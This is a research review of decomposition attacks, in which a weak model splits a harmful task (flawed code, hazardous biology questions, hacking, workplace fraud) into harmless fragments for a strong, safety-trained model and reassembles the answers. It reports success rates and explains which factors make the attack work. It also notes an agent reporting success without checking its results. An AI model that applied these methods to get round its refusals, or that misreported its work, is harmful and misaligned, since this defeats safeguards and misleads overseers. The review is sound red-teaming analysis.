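Jones and colleagues ran the first large test of the attack in 2024, with two kinds of planner. The first was a person, who chose how to split the task of writing a working program that contained a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, which made 300 cases. The researchers used the same two-step plan for every case, giving the demanding, harmless part to a strong model and the simple, harmful part to a weak one.

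Llama 2 70B, one of the weak models, succeeded in 2.0% of cases when it did the whole task at once and 3.3% when it did both steps itself. Claude 3 Opus refused every time. Together they succeeded in 42.7% of cases. Jones and colleagues say in their published summary that combining models sometimes improved results tenfold, and this pair is an example. Other pairs gained much less. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24.3% of cases alone and 49.7% with help from Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose from 25.3% to 31.3%, and did not improve at all with a smaller Claude model.

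To measure the success rates, GPT-4 judged from reading each program whether it would run and whether it had the intended flaw. Nobody ran the programs. The researchers said that paying experts to check 12,000 outputs would have been too expensive, and admitted that some of them struggled to judge the code without AI help. They argued that GPT-4's mistakes should affect single models and pairs equally. But they may favor pairs, because a weak model that starts from a strong model's code will probably produce tidier code, which GPT-4 might mistake for working code. Still, it is hard to explain a rise from 3% to 43% by grading errors alone. In a separate experiment on sexually explicit images, the researchers graded the results themselves, and the pair again did better than either model alone.

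The human-planned test is weak evidence about whether attackers can plan, because the researchers already knew how to divide the task. But they needed only one plan for all 300 cases. This counts against the third premise, because a plan that works for a whole class of tasks can be passed on to people who could not have devised it.

In the second kind of test, the weak model did the planning. Jones and colleagues gave it 130 hacking tasks and had it propose three related but harmless tasks for each. A strong model solved the harmless tasks, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original. The best pair, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus, completed 21.5% of the tasks, compared with 10.8% for Mixtral alone. When Mixtral solved the related tasks itself, it completed 8.5%, so the improvement came from the strong model's solutions. Mistral 7B, a weaker planner, went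 from 2.3% to 5.4% when paired with Claude 3 Opus.

The harmless tasks in this test were more like worked examples in a textbook than parts of the hacking task. The weak model therefore never had to identify every necessary part, and missing one did not necessarily make the attempt fail. An attacker can thus benefit without strictly splitting the task, although the assembler then has to do more of the work.

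The same method gave smaller gains when the aim was to write posts that would turn people against a politician. GPT-4 simulated the people and judged whether the posts would work. For posts aimed at one simulated person, Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time directly and 68.0% when it first solved related tasks without help. Having Claude 3 Opus solve those tasks instead raised the rate only to 71.7%, a difference within the margin of error. For posts that had to influence two people at once, the three rates were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%. On this task, much of the gain came from Mistral 7B's own preparation.

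The 43% and 22% figures come from different tasks and different definitions of a split, so they don't show that human planners are twice as good as models. Brown and colleagues also object that strong models do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues provide. If so, an attacker could have asked a strong model directly, without splitting the task.

### A small model planning for GPT-5

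Brown and colleagues wanted questions that strong models would refuse and weak models could not answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, to make them harder and more harmful. They kept a question only if three capable models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and two weaker models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five. Fifty biology questions out of thousands of candidates met all three conditions.

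Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, wrote the subquestions, sent them to the strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer to the original question. The researchers limited every attack, including the jailbreaks they tested for comparison, to twelve calls to the strong model per question.

They then tried to improve the planner without teaching it anything harmful. They collected 700 examples of o3-mini, a more capable model, splitting ordinary exam questions, and trained Qwen on them. The new version of the attack also used more subquestions. The table gives the percentage of the 50 questions answered correctly:

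| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split by the original planner | Split by the trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Splitting outperformed jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. On models that were easier to jailbreak, splitting was often no better. The gains were smaller on a further set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of those questions in the first place.

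The trained planner is the best evidence in these studies against the second premise. Its training examples were unrelated to dangerous biology, yet its subquestions drew more useful answers from most of the strong models. To check whether training had also added relevant knowledge, the researchers had Qwen answer the subquestions instead of a strong model, and the trained planner then did no better than the original. Training had improved how it asked about dangerous biology without teaching it the subject. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers changed the number of subquestions at the same time. With GPT-5 the gain was about 5 points, not much larger than the margin of error.

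The headline comparison, from 1.3% to 45.3%, makes the attack look more powerful than it was. The questions have four options, so an attacker who guesses will get about 25% right. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. A fairer baseline is Qwen doing every step itself, including answering the subquestions, which scored between 27.6% and 33.2%. Compared with that, GPT-5's answers added 12 to 18 points with the original planner and 17 to 23 with the trained one. If the attacker knows some answers and guesses the rest, the original planner's 45.3% corresponds to knowing about 27% of the answers, and the trained planner's 50.6% to about 34%.

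The multiple-choice format also removed much of the planning, because Qwen received the four options with the question and could use them to decide what to ask. If the gardener had to choose between four sealants for a damp greenhouse, an obvious plan would be to ask how each one copes with damp. Writing that plan would take no expertise, and the plan would cover everything needed to choose. The experiment gave the planner a precise goal and a short list of candidates, so it hardly tested the first premise.

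The answer key may also be unreliable. It counts an answer as correct if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it, and no biologist checked it. Where all three gave the same wrong answer, the attack earns credit for repeating it. The key may also favour Qwen3-235B, because a Qwen3 model helped to set it. In the team's test of larger open models, Qwen3-235B scored 73% without help and gained nothing from GPT-5's answers. That 73% may be somewhat inflated, and the lack of any gain may understate how well the attack works. The same model gained 12 points when Gemini 2.5 answered the fragments instead.

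Those larger models made the attack considerably more successful. With GPT-5 answering, they reached between 71% and 78%, even though they had no training in planning and used only six subquestions. They may have written better subquestions than the small model or used the replies better. But they also had more biology knowledge, so we can't tell from this result how much better planning helped.

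*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) offers a theorem that helps explain why Brown and colleagues got worse results from splitting than from asking directly when the strong model was willing to answer. It states that splitting a problem can pay off only if

P(good split and correct merging) > P(correct direct answer)

The left-hand side has to be larger because the solver may also get some of the parts wrong. If the strong model is willing to answer directly and would be right 80% of the time, splitting the task lowers accuracy even when the planner and assembler succeed 70% of the time. If the strong model refuses, the attacker's alternative is the weak model's own answer, which may be little better than a guess, so a mediocre plan is worth using. People who argue that attackers lack the expertise to split tasks well tend to overlook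 this because they compare the attacker's plan with an expert's instead of with the attacker's alternative.

Better answers can also make up for some of a plan's weaknesses. Liao and colleagues kept one 14-billion-parameter model as planner and assembler and changed only the model that answered the questions. Within the two model families they compared, larger models tended to give results that a panel of AI judges considered more useful. However, the main measure was which of two results the judges preferred, which does not show that either would work in practice.

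### Getting a plan from someone else

The third premise is that the attacker lacks the understanding needed to plan. This is often false for a trained specialist who is missing one part of the task. It is usually true for a novice, but a novice can get the plan from a more knowledgeable person, a published description of a similar project or a weak model.

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) provides some evidence that non-experts benefit when a task is split up for them. The researchers trained a model to divide programming solutions into parts, using records of how people had repaired faulty programs. They then gave its splits to non-experts repairing such programs. The splits made little difference on problems that took less than 25 minutes. On problems that took more than 40 minutes, where participants were most likely to lack the necessary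 skill, the splits helped them work faster and produce better programs.

An attacker would find it harder to get such help. The model in that study could read the whole problem, but a strong model that reads the whole harmful task will refuse it. The attacker has to get the plan from a weak model or hide the purpose of the request, and hiding it may remove details the planner needs. This obstacle shrinks as weak models improve, particularly when they run as agents that can revise a plan after each result.

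A novice who borrows a plan must also judge whether it is any good. Our gardener could get a weak model to list the parts of a greenhouse controller and then ask a strong model about each one. If the list left out the gap between the heater's thresholds, the answers might not reveal the mistake. In laboratory trials, novices have had trouble asking useful questions even when they could see their own work going wrong. The gardener would at least hear the heater clicking and could ask why. An attacker can repair an incomplete plan in this way, without having understood the task at the start, if testing is quick and cheap. The missing expertise matters much more when testing is slow, expensive or dangerous, because the plan then has to be nearly right before anyone tries it.

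## How errors and lost context accumulate during reassembly

Even with a sound plan and an answer to every question, the assembler may end up with something that doesn't work. Four faults can cause this, and the greenhouse controller could suffer from any of them:

- A fragment is wrong. The strong model supplies a formula for reading the soil sensor, but the formula is the wrong way round, so the controller treats wet soil as dry and keeps watering.
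- A fragment is missing. Nobody asked what the controller should do if a cable comes loose. A disconnected temperature sensor reads as zero degrees, and the heater stays on all night.
- Two fragments are right but incompatible. One answer recommends a sensor that sends signals of up to 5 volts, and another recommends a small computer whose inputs can take only 3.3. Each part works until the gardener connects them.
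- The join is faulty. The answers are right and fit together, but the gardener plugs the humidity sensor into the socket that the program reads as temperature.

Checking the answers one at a time can reveal only wrong fragments. To find incompatible fragments, the assembler has to compare the answers with each other, and to find missing ones, they have to compare the whole set with what the device must do. They can find a faulty join only by inspecting or testing the assembled parts, because the join doesn't exist before assembly.

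### How errors multiply

The simplest model covers wrong fragments alone. Suppose that the result needs *n* fragments, that each is right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and that one wrong fragment ruins the result. Then

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

If 12 fragments are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or 54%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to calculate how many steps a task can have before its chance of success falls to half. That number is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy of each step. It is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once accuracy is high, a small improvement allows much longer tasks.

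The other faults lower the chance of success further. Incompatibilities arise between pairs of fragments, and 12 fragments form 66 pairs. If each pair had a 1% chance of conflict, all 66 would be compatible only 52% of the time, and the overall chance of success would fall to 28%. This example overstates the risk of conflict, because in most devices few parts affect each other.

The assembler doesn't have to accept every answer, however. Suppose that a check catches a share *d* of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, and that the assembler asks again whenever it catches an error. On each attempt, the assembler accepts a right answer with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Anything else leads to another attempt, so an accepted fragment is right with probability

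*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If the check catches half of the errors, each fragment has a 97.4% chance of being right, and the chance that all 12 are right rises from 54% to 73%. With a perfect check and unlimited retries, that chance approaches 100%, even if the model is often wrong. If each answer were right only half the time, 12 unchecked answers would all be right once in 4,096 attempts on average. An assembler with a perfect check would need about 24 answers to get all 12 fragments right.

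The table gives the chance that every fragment is right when the model answers correctly 95% of the time:

| Wrong answers caught | 6 fragments | 12 fragments | 120 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 54% | 0.2% |
| Half | 86% | 73% | 4% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 53% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99% | 94% |

An attacker with 120 fragments and a check that catches 90% of errors does about as well as one with 12 fragments and no check.

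A check that also rejects right answers is worth less. If it rejects a share *f* of them, the formula becomes

*p*(1 − *f*)/(*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

When *f* equals *d*, this reduces to *p*, the same as with no check. An assembler who can't tell good answers from bad ones therefore gains nothing by throwing some away, no matter how many.

### When errors are not independent

Errors often cluster, which can help the attacker. Suppose a model answers all 12 questions correctly for 95 tasks out of 100 and all 12 incorrectly for the other five. Each answer is still right 95% of the time, but the whole set is correct for 95% of the tasks, instead of the 54% expected if errors were independent.

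Clustering also makes retries less useful. A model that gave a wrong answer because it has learned something false will probably give the same answer again. A second model will catch the error only if it hasn't learned the same falsehood.

Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

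These were multiple-choice tests, which probably exaggerate the overlap because they offer only a few wrong answers. But some mistakes are common on open questions too. If most online guides misread a certain soil sensor, several models may repeat the mistake, and the gardener will take their agreement as confirmation. Testing the sensor in a cup of wet soil would be a better check, because the reading doesn't depend on what the guides say.

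Voting works better when steps are tiny and mistakes are scattered. One system used voting to complete a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error.

### When one model loses track

Much of the evidence on how errors accumulate comes from tests of a single model on harmless tasks. In 2022, Press and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models often failed to combine facts they could recall separately. A model might correctly name a book's author and give that person's year of birth, but fail when asked in a single question what year the book's author was born. The compositionality gap is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it gets every part right.

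Newer models still have the gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it at 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which works through a problem before answering. Among Llama 3 models, it fell from 72% for the smallest to 39% for the largest, but most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes. The gap also depends heavily on how a model is trained after its initial training. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), the failure rate varied by more than 40 percentage points between these training methods, even when counting only questions whose component facts the model reliably knew.

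The gap is weak evidence for the recombination bottleneck. It is largest when a model has to give the final answer without writing out intermediate steps. An attacker who splits the question gets the author's name first and puts it in the next question, which avoids the step that is hard for models. Splitting may therefore help with simple chains of facts.

Models also do worse when their instructions arrive in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model received either the whole problem at once or one fact per message from a simulated user. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations,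 performance was 39% lower on average when the facts came one at a time. The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early, and then rely on those answers.

An assembler can avoid most of this loss. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their normal performance. The list worked better in a new conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% that way and 59.1% when the facts came one at a time. Restating all the facts at the end of the longer conversation raised the score only to 76.6%, apparently because the earlier wrong attempts still misled the model. Translation, which a model can do a few sentences at a time, showed no such loss.

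The 95.1% figure shows that little is lost in gathering the pieces when they are good. It doesn't show that a model can repair a set that contains errors or contradictions, because each list consisted of correct statements about one consistent problem. The pieces were also parts of the question, whereas an attacker has to join parts of the answer.

Later models have improved, but the problem remains. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which models lost 33% on average, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six kinds of task, scored out of 1. When the instructions came in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*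 (2026) reports that training models on split-up arithmetic problems also improved their performance on other tasks.

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. They replayed the conversations with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear right answer, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. Clearing the history removes useful work along with the mistakes, so an assembler does best if it can tell which parts are useful and keep those.

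### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues studied how errors build up when a model doesn't have to plan or use outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69.

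The models' accuracy fell as they went on, partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Planting wrong totals in the conversation history led the models to make more errors at turn 100. Larger models did better in long conversations but were still affected by the planted errors. Removing the earlier turns helped. Taking a majority vote helped only slightly, and asking models to check their own totals didn't fully solve the problem. Models that reasoned before each answer were not affected by the planted errors.

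Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single reply. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps, so a task with a dozen steps would almost never fail by chance.

But designing something is much harder than adding numbers. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event mechanically causes the next. In one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both running in the Claude Code agent scaffold, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in a different scaffold, Codex. Even recent models can therefore lose track of long tasks, but how much their performance drops depends on the scaffold.

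Starting a new conversation for each step doesn't remove errors already in the draft. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 professions and then undo each edit. One task was to split a charity's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merge the files back together in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. Each edit took place in a separate session, so only the document carried over.

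After 20 edits, the three best models had degraded the documents by 25% on average. The models often reproduced a document almost perfectly for several rounds, then lost 10 points or more in a single round, and such rounds accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Tasks that involved splitting and merging were among the hardest. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for an assembler to notice.

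Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss. Performance is also improving quickly. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, but GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. The models available at the end of 2026 are even stronger, so the average loss is probably smaller now.

### When someone else joins the parts

The experiments described so far provide little evidence about incompatibility, because one model did all the work. Tests in which two software agents each write part of a program are closer to a decomposition attack because each agent, like the strong model answering separate questions, works without knowing everything the other is doing.

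*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) set 652 tasks in which two agents each added a feature to the same program. Software then merged their code and tested whether both features worked. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features. Letting the agents send messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate, so code can merge without visible conflict and still not work.

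Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, distinguished two ways in which separate work can fail to combine. In some tasks, the two halves had to agree on a format. For example, one agent might write code that returns a plain list when the other agent's code expects labelled entries. In other tasks, the agents had to change the same code in ways that would clash unless someone found a design that satisfied both requests. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests when Claude Opus 4.8 did the work:

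| Arrangement | Halves that must agree on a format | Halves that clash |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |
| Two agents, the second continuing from the first one's code | 77% | 54% |
| One agent with both requests and the tests | 100% | 98% |
| Two agents, each with the tests for its own half | Not tested | 38% |

Six combinations of open models and agent scaffolds showed the same pattern. Their average success rate on the clashing tasks fell from 60% to 19% when two agents worked separately.

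The agents had often done their own halves correctly. Across all the versions in which two agents worked at once, in 58% of the failures on clashing tasks, each half passed its own tests but no way of merging them passed the combined tests. When the halves only had to agree on a format, 53% of the failures occurred because the halves merged cleanly but used different names or data formats.

This is good evidence that correct parts can combine into a result that fails, but it overstates how often that happens. The researchers chose tasks in which simply combining two correct halves would fail, or in which the halves had to share a format. They also joined the halves mostly mechanically. On tasks whose halves conflicted, adding a small model to resolve the conflicts raised the success rate only from 14% to 16%.

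Unlike these merging tools, the assembler in a decomposition attack knows the parent task and can read all the answers. The setup where a second agent continued from the first one's code is therefore a better comparison, and it recovered most of the lost performance at about the same cost. But the second agent was Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model working on a harmless task. An attacker who has to use a weak model to join the answers may not do as well.

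A planner can also prevent some incompatibilities. *The Specification Gap* (2026), which studied agents writing parts of the same Python program, recommends that their instructions specify how to structure the data as well as what the code should do. Similarly, the gardener could mention in every question that the controller runs on 3.3 volts, but only if they know the voltage matters. For a harmful task, the extra detail could reveal more of the purpose.

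### What an attacker gains from detecting errors

In Mediratta's experiment, access to the tests helped a single agent more than anything else did, raising its success rate on clashing tasks from 62% to 98%. Tests are most useful when they cover the finished result, so two separate agents gained much less from tests for their own halves, which did not check whether the halves worked together.

An attacker could instead use fewer fragments. In the simple model, the expected number of remaining errors is roughly *n*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so halving the number of fragments helps about as much as catching half of the errors. But the strong model is more likely to refuse larger fragments, so an attacker may have to accept the loss of accuracy that Brown and colleagues found when they split questions. A good check can remove 90% or 99% of the errors without making the questions any more suspicious,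 so the ability to detect errors matters more than the number of fragments.

A check is also more useful if it shows where the error is. If the pump starts whenever the gardener opens a vent, the fault is probably in the wiring or the few lines of code that control those two parts. But if the seedlings die, the error could be in any of a dozen answers.

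## Recombination in software: controlled tests

An assembler who can easily test the finished result can tolerate many mistakes along the way, and software is the easiest product to test. The gardener can run the greenhouse program on a laptop before buying any sensors, feed it made-up temperatures and print what it would do. Simulating a winter takes seconds. If the heater would click on and off all night, the printout will show hundreds of switches instead of a handful, and the gardener can change a line and run the program again.

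### Why software is easier to put together

Programmers design the parts of a program to fit together. A function, the building block of most programs, takes certain inputs and returns an output. One answer might supply a function that turns a sensor's voltage into a temperature, and another a function that turns a temperature into a heater setting. The assembler can connect them without understanding how either works, as long as the output of one suits the input of the other. Because both functions handle plain numbers, the gardener could still pass degrees Fahrenheit to a function that expects Celsius, but one trial with a known temperature would reveal the error.

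When a program fails, the error message often shows the cause. In one of Khatua and colleagues' tests of paired coding agents, one agent added functions to a file while its partner rewrote the same part of it. The merging software found no conflicts, but the merged file lacked the new functions. The program then stopped with an error message that named a missing function and the module it should have been in. Someone with no programming training could paste that message into a chatbot and ask what to do.

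Other faults produce no such message. Another pair's merged program kept a faulty pattern for recognising ID codes, and a failed test exposed the mistake. Without the test, the program might have run for months with the fault.

Tests can also show whether a failure comes from a faulty part or from the way the parts were joined. Mediratta and colleagues scored the two agents' halves both separately and together to identify cases where each half worked alone but the pair failed. An assembler can do the same by testing each part before connecting it.

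Finally, anyone can copy a working program. Once one gardener gets the controller's program right and posts it online, other gardeners can use it without doing the planning or joining themselves. An attacker likewise needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A low success rate in a benchmark may therefore be enough for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked.

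### From working fragments to working programs

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, counted how many split-up programming tasks passed each stage from plan to finished program. To select tasks for a larger study, they screened 491 synthetic cybersecurity tasks in a sandbox, an isolated system where programs can do no damage. Each task required a program that produced two to six outputs, each with its own tests.

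Two commercial models refused every task when they received it whole. An unrestricted model with 35 billion parameters, running locally, then wrote one request for each required output. A strong model answered each request once, and the researchers joined the answers and tested the complete program.

| Stage | Passed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a valid plan | 491 | 491 | 100% |
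| Answers in a usable format | 2,038 | 2,149 | 95% |
| Answers that passed their own tests | 1,845 | 2,149 | 86% |
| Tasks that worked when assembled | 262 | 491 | 53% |

The perfect planning score is weak evidence of planning skill, because a plan only needed the right format to count as "valid." The tasks also listed the required outputs, so the planner just had to write a request for each one. An attacker with a vaguer goal would first have to work out which outputs were needed.

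The losses came later, and bad fragments could account for all of them, since 304 fragments failed their tests and only 229 tasks failed. If errors were independent, an average of 4.4 fragments per task, with 86% of them correct, would mean that about 51% of the tasks worked, close to the actual 53%. Joining the fragments therefore seems to have caused few failures, probably because the researchers had specified each output in advance.

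Sun's team also allowed no retries. In the failed tasks, about 70% of the fragments had passed their tests, so a typical failure had one or two bad fragments out of four or five. An attacker with the same tests would know which fragments to request again. If a second request had the same 86% chance of success, more than 90% of the programs would work. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that has failed a request once is more likely to fail it again. The attacker would also have to write the tests without a correct solution to work from, which Sun's team had for every task.

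*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems, shows a much larger drop in success from the separate parts to the whole task. For each problem, a model has to write a formal specification of what the program should do, the program itself, and a proof that the program meets the specification. When tested on each task separately, GPT-5.5 got 97.5% of the programs, 57.2% of the specifications and 13.8% of the proofs right. It got all three right for 6.8% of the problems.

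Multiplying the three separate rates gives 7.7%, so nearly all of the drop comes from the difficulty of the parts, especially the proofs. An attacker can usually skip the proofs because they need a working program, not proof that it will always work.

### Workplace tasks for software agents

Whereas Sun's team tested finished programs, Kothamasu and colleagues tested agents that changed things in a working computer system. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, cloud storage and a messaging service. Nearly half of the tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime, and the rest range from data theft to harassment.

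GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, acted as the planner and split each task into between three and nine fragments, with an average of six. The researchers gave an agent the fragments one at a time and cleared its conversation history after each. In a separate test, the agent received the whole task in a single request. A task counted as complete only if it passed every checkpoint. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks, except in the last column:

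| Agent | Refused the whole task | Refused a fragment | Completed the whole task | Completed the split task | Failed split tasks with no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 | 74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 | 74 |
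| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 97 |

Splitting the tasks raised every agent's success rate, which had been zero for five of them. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model that had refused relatively few of the whole tasks.

Most of the remaining failures involved no refusal, and Kothamasu and colleagues attribute these to a lack of capability. Misusing a service, such as by sending it a malformed command, was the most common cause for four of the agents, but no cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's failures. Some agents couldn't find the right table or ran out of steps.

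In one case, GPT-5-mini misread a reply and passed the wrong value to the next step, so the rest of the steps achieved nothing. The agent reported success without checking any of its intermediate results. An assembler who had looked at the first output might have caught the mistake.

The capability category may be too broad, however, because it includes every failure without an explicit refusal. It would count an agent that quietly stopped trying because the request's purpose looked suspicious. Grading errors are a smaller concern, since GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150 checkpoints that it helped to judge.

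The small unrestricted model that completed none of the tasks was a version of Llama 3.1. It is a poor baseline for measuring uplift because it attempted each task only as a whole, and it might have completed some of them with GPT-4o's plan.

Qwen3-Coder-30B is a better baseline because anyone can download it and the researchers did test it on the split tasks. It completed 32% of them, so GPT-5-mini's advantage over a model that an attacker could run privately was about 36 points, roughly half the 68 points that a comparison with the Llama model suggests.

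Qwen's results also suggest that splitting tasks helps an agent complete them, as well as avoiding refusals. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, Qwen completed 21% when they were whole and 33% when they were split. The comparison is rough, because Qwen refused different numbers of tasks in the two conditions. But the planner's list of short, explicit steps seems to have helped Qwen, even though it was usually willing to do the whole task.

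### How the design made joining easier

Kothamasu and colleagues built the tasks so that they would split. They drew 101 template tasks by hand as diagrams of dependent steps, then filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 actions available in the simulated workplace. Where the output of one action didn't suit the input of the next, their software inserted a conversion step. GPT-4o had to make its own plan without seeing the diagrams, but the researchers had already mapped out a series of compatible steps for each task. This is a sensible way to test whether agents refuse fragments, but it can't show how many of the harmful tasks that attackers care about would split this well.

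The team's comparison with an earlier benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, suggests that the effect of splitting depends on the choice of tasks. MT-AgentRisk takes tasks from other test sets, whose designers did not have splitting in mind, and spreads them over several messages. Splitting raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on those tasks from 33% to 49% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32% to 45%. On DecompBench, it raised both agents' success rates from zero to 68%.

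Part of the reason is that the agents had refused fewer of the whole tasks in MT-AgentRisk, so splitting could add less. They also refused more of the fragments. But both agents also completed a smaller share of the split tasks they didn't refuse than they did on DecompBench, as one would expect if tasks made for splitting are easier to do in pieces. Qwen3-Coder-30B did better on MT-AgentRisk (51%) than on DecompBench (32%), so the evidence is mixed.

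The planner also had more information than many attackers would. GPT-4o received the whole harmful task and a description of the simulated systems, which gave it the exact goal and the names of the relevant files and tables. A dishonest employee might know as much, but an outsider would have to find it out. Finding a planner that accepts the whole task is probably less of an obstacle, since GPT-4o did and an open model from 2026 could probably replace it.

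The design limited the attack in one respect. GPT-4o wrote the entire plan before the agent started and was never given the results, so it couldn't correct a step that had gone wrong. A real attacker could look at each result and adjust the next request.

The shared computer system probably helped the most. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history between fragments but left its files and database changes in place, so if one step saved a list to a file, the next could open it. Nobody had to copy text between conversations, notice that two answers disagreed, or rewrite one to fit the other.

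DecompBench's setup is like a gardener hiring a different electrician each day to work on the same controller. The electrician connecting the pump would find the sensors already wired and could check their voltage. A gardener with six written answers from electricians who had never seen the controller would have much more to do. DecompBench is therefore good evidence about agents acting in a system that the attacker can already reach, but much weaker evidence about separate answers that the attacker has to combine elsewhere.

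Even with this help, the agents most often made their first error near the end. Kothamasu and colleagues looked at 198 attempts in which GPT-5-mini failed without refusing. The first error came in the first third of the steps in 28% of them, in the middle third in 15%, and in the last third in 57%. If errors were equally likely at every step, first errors would be slightly more common early on. Late steps rely on more of the earlier results, so the pattern may reflect the difficulty of combining those results. But late steps may also be harder for other reasons, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

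### Longer tasks and stronger agents

If every step carried the same risk of failure, agents would also fail more often on tasks with more steps. Given its overall success rate, GPT-5-mini would then complete about 78% of four-step tasks and 60% of eight-step tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent trend of this kind across the seven agents.

The benchmark wasn't set up to measure the effect of length, so longer sequences could still be harder to complete. The short and long sequences came from different tasks, and only one task had three steps and only one had nine. GPT-4o also chose the number of steps. If it split the harder tasks into smaller steps, the longer sequences would have had easier steps, which could hide the added difficulty of having more of them. A proper test would split the same tasks into four steps and then into eight.

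More surprisingly, some of the stronger models did worse than weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on the split tasks was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and Claude Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records of the agents' work and concluded that the stronger models had failed by overthinking.

Refusals explain some of the difference, since both stronger models refused fragments more than twice as often as the smaller ones. Leaving out the tasks each agent refused narrows the gaps to about 15 and 23 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gaps. The researchers ran the stronger models only once, but with 253 tasks the margin of error on each success rate is about 6 points.

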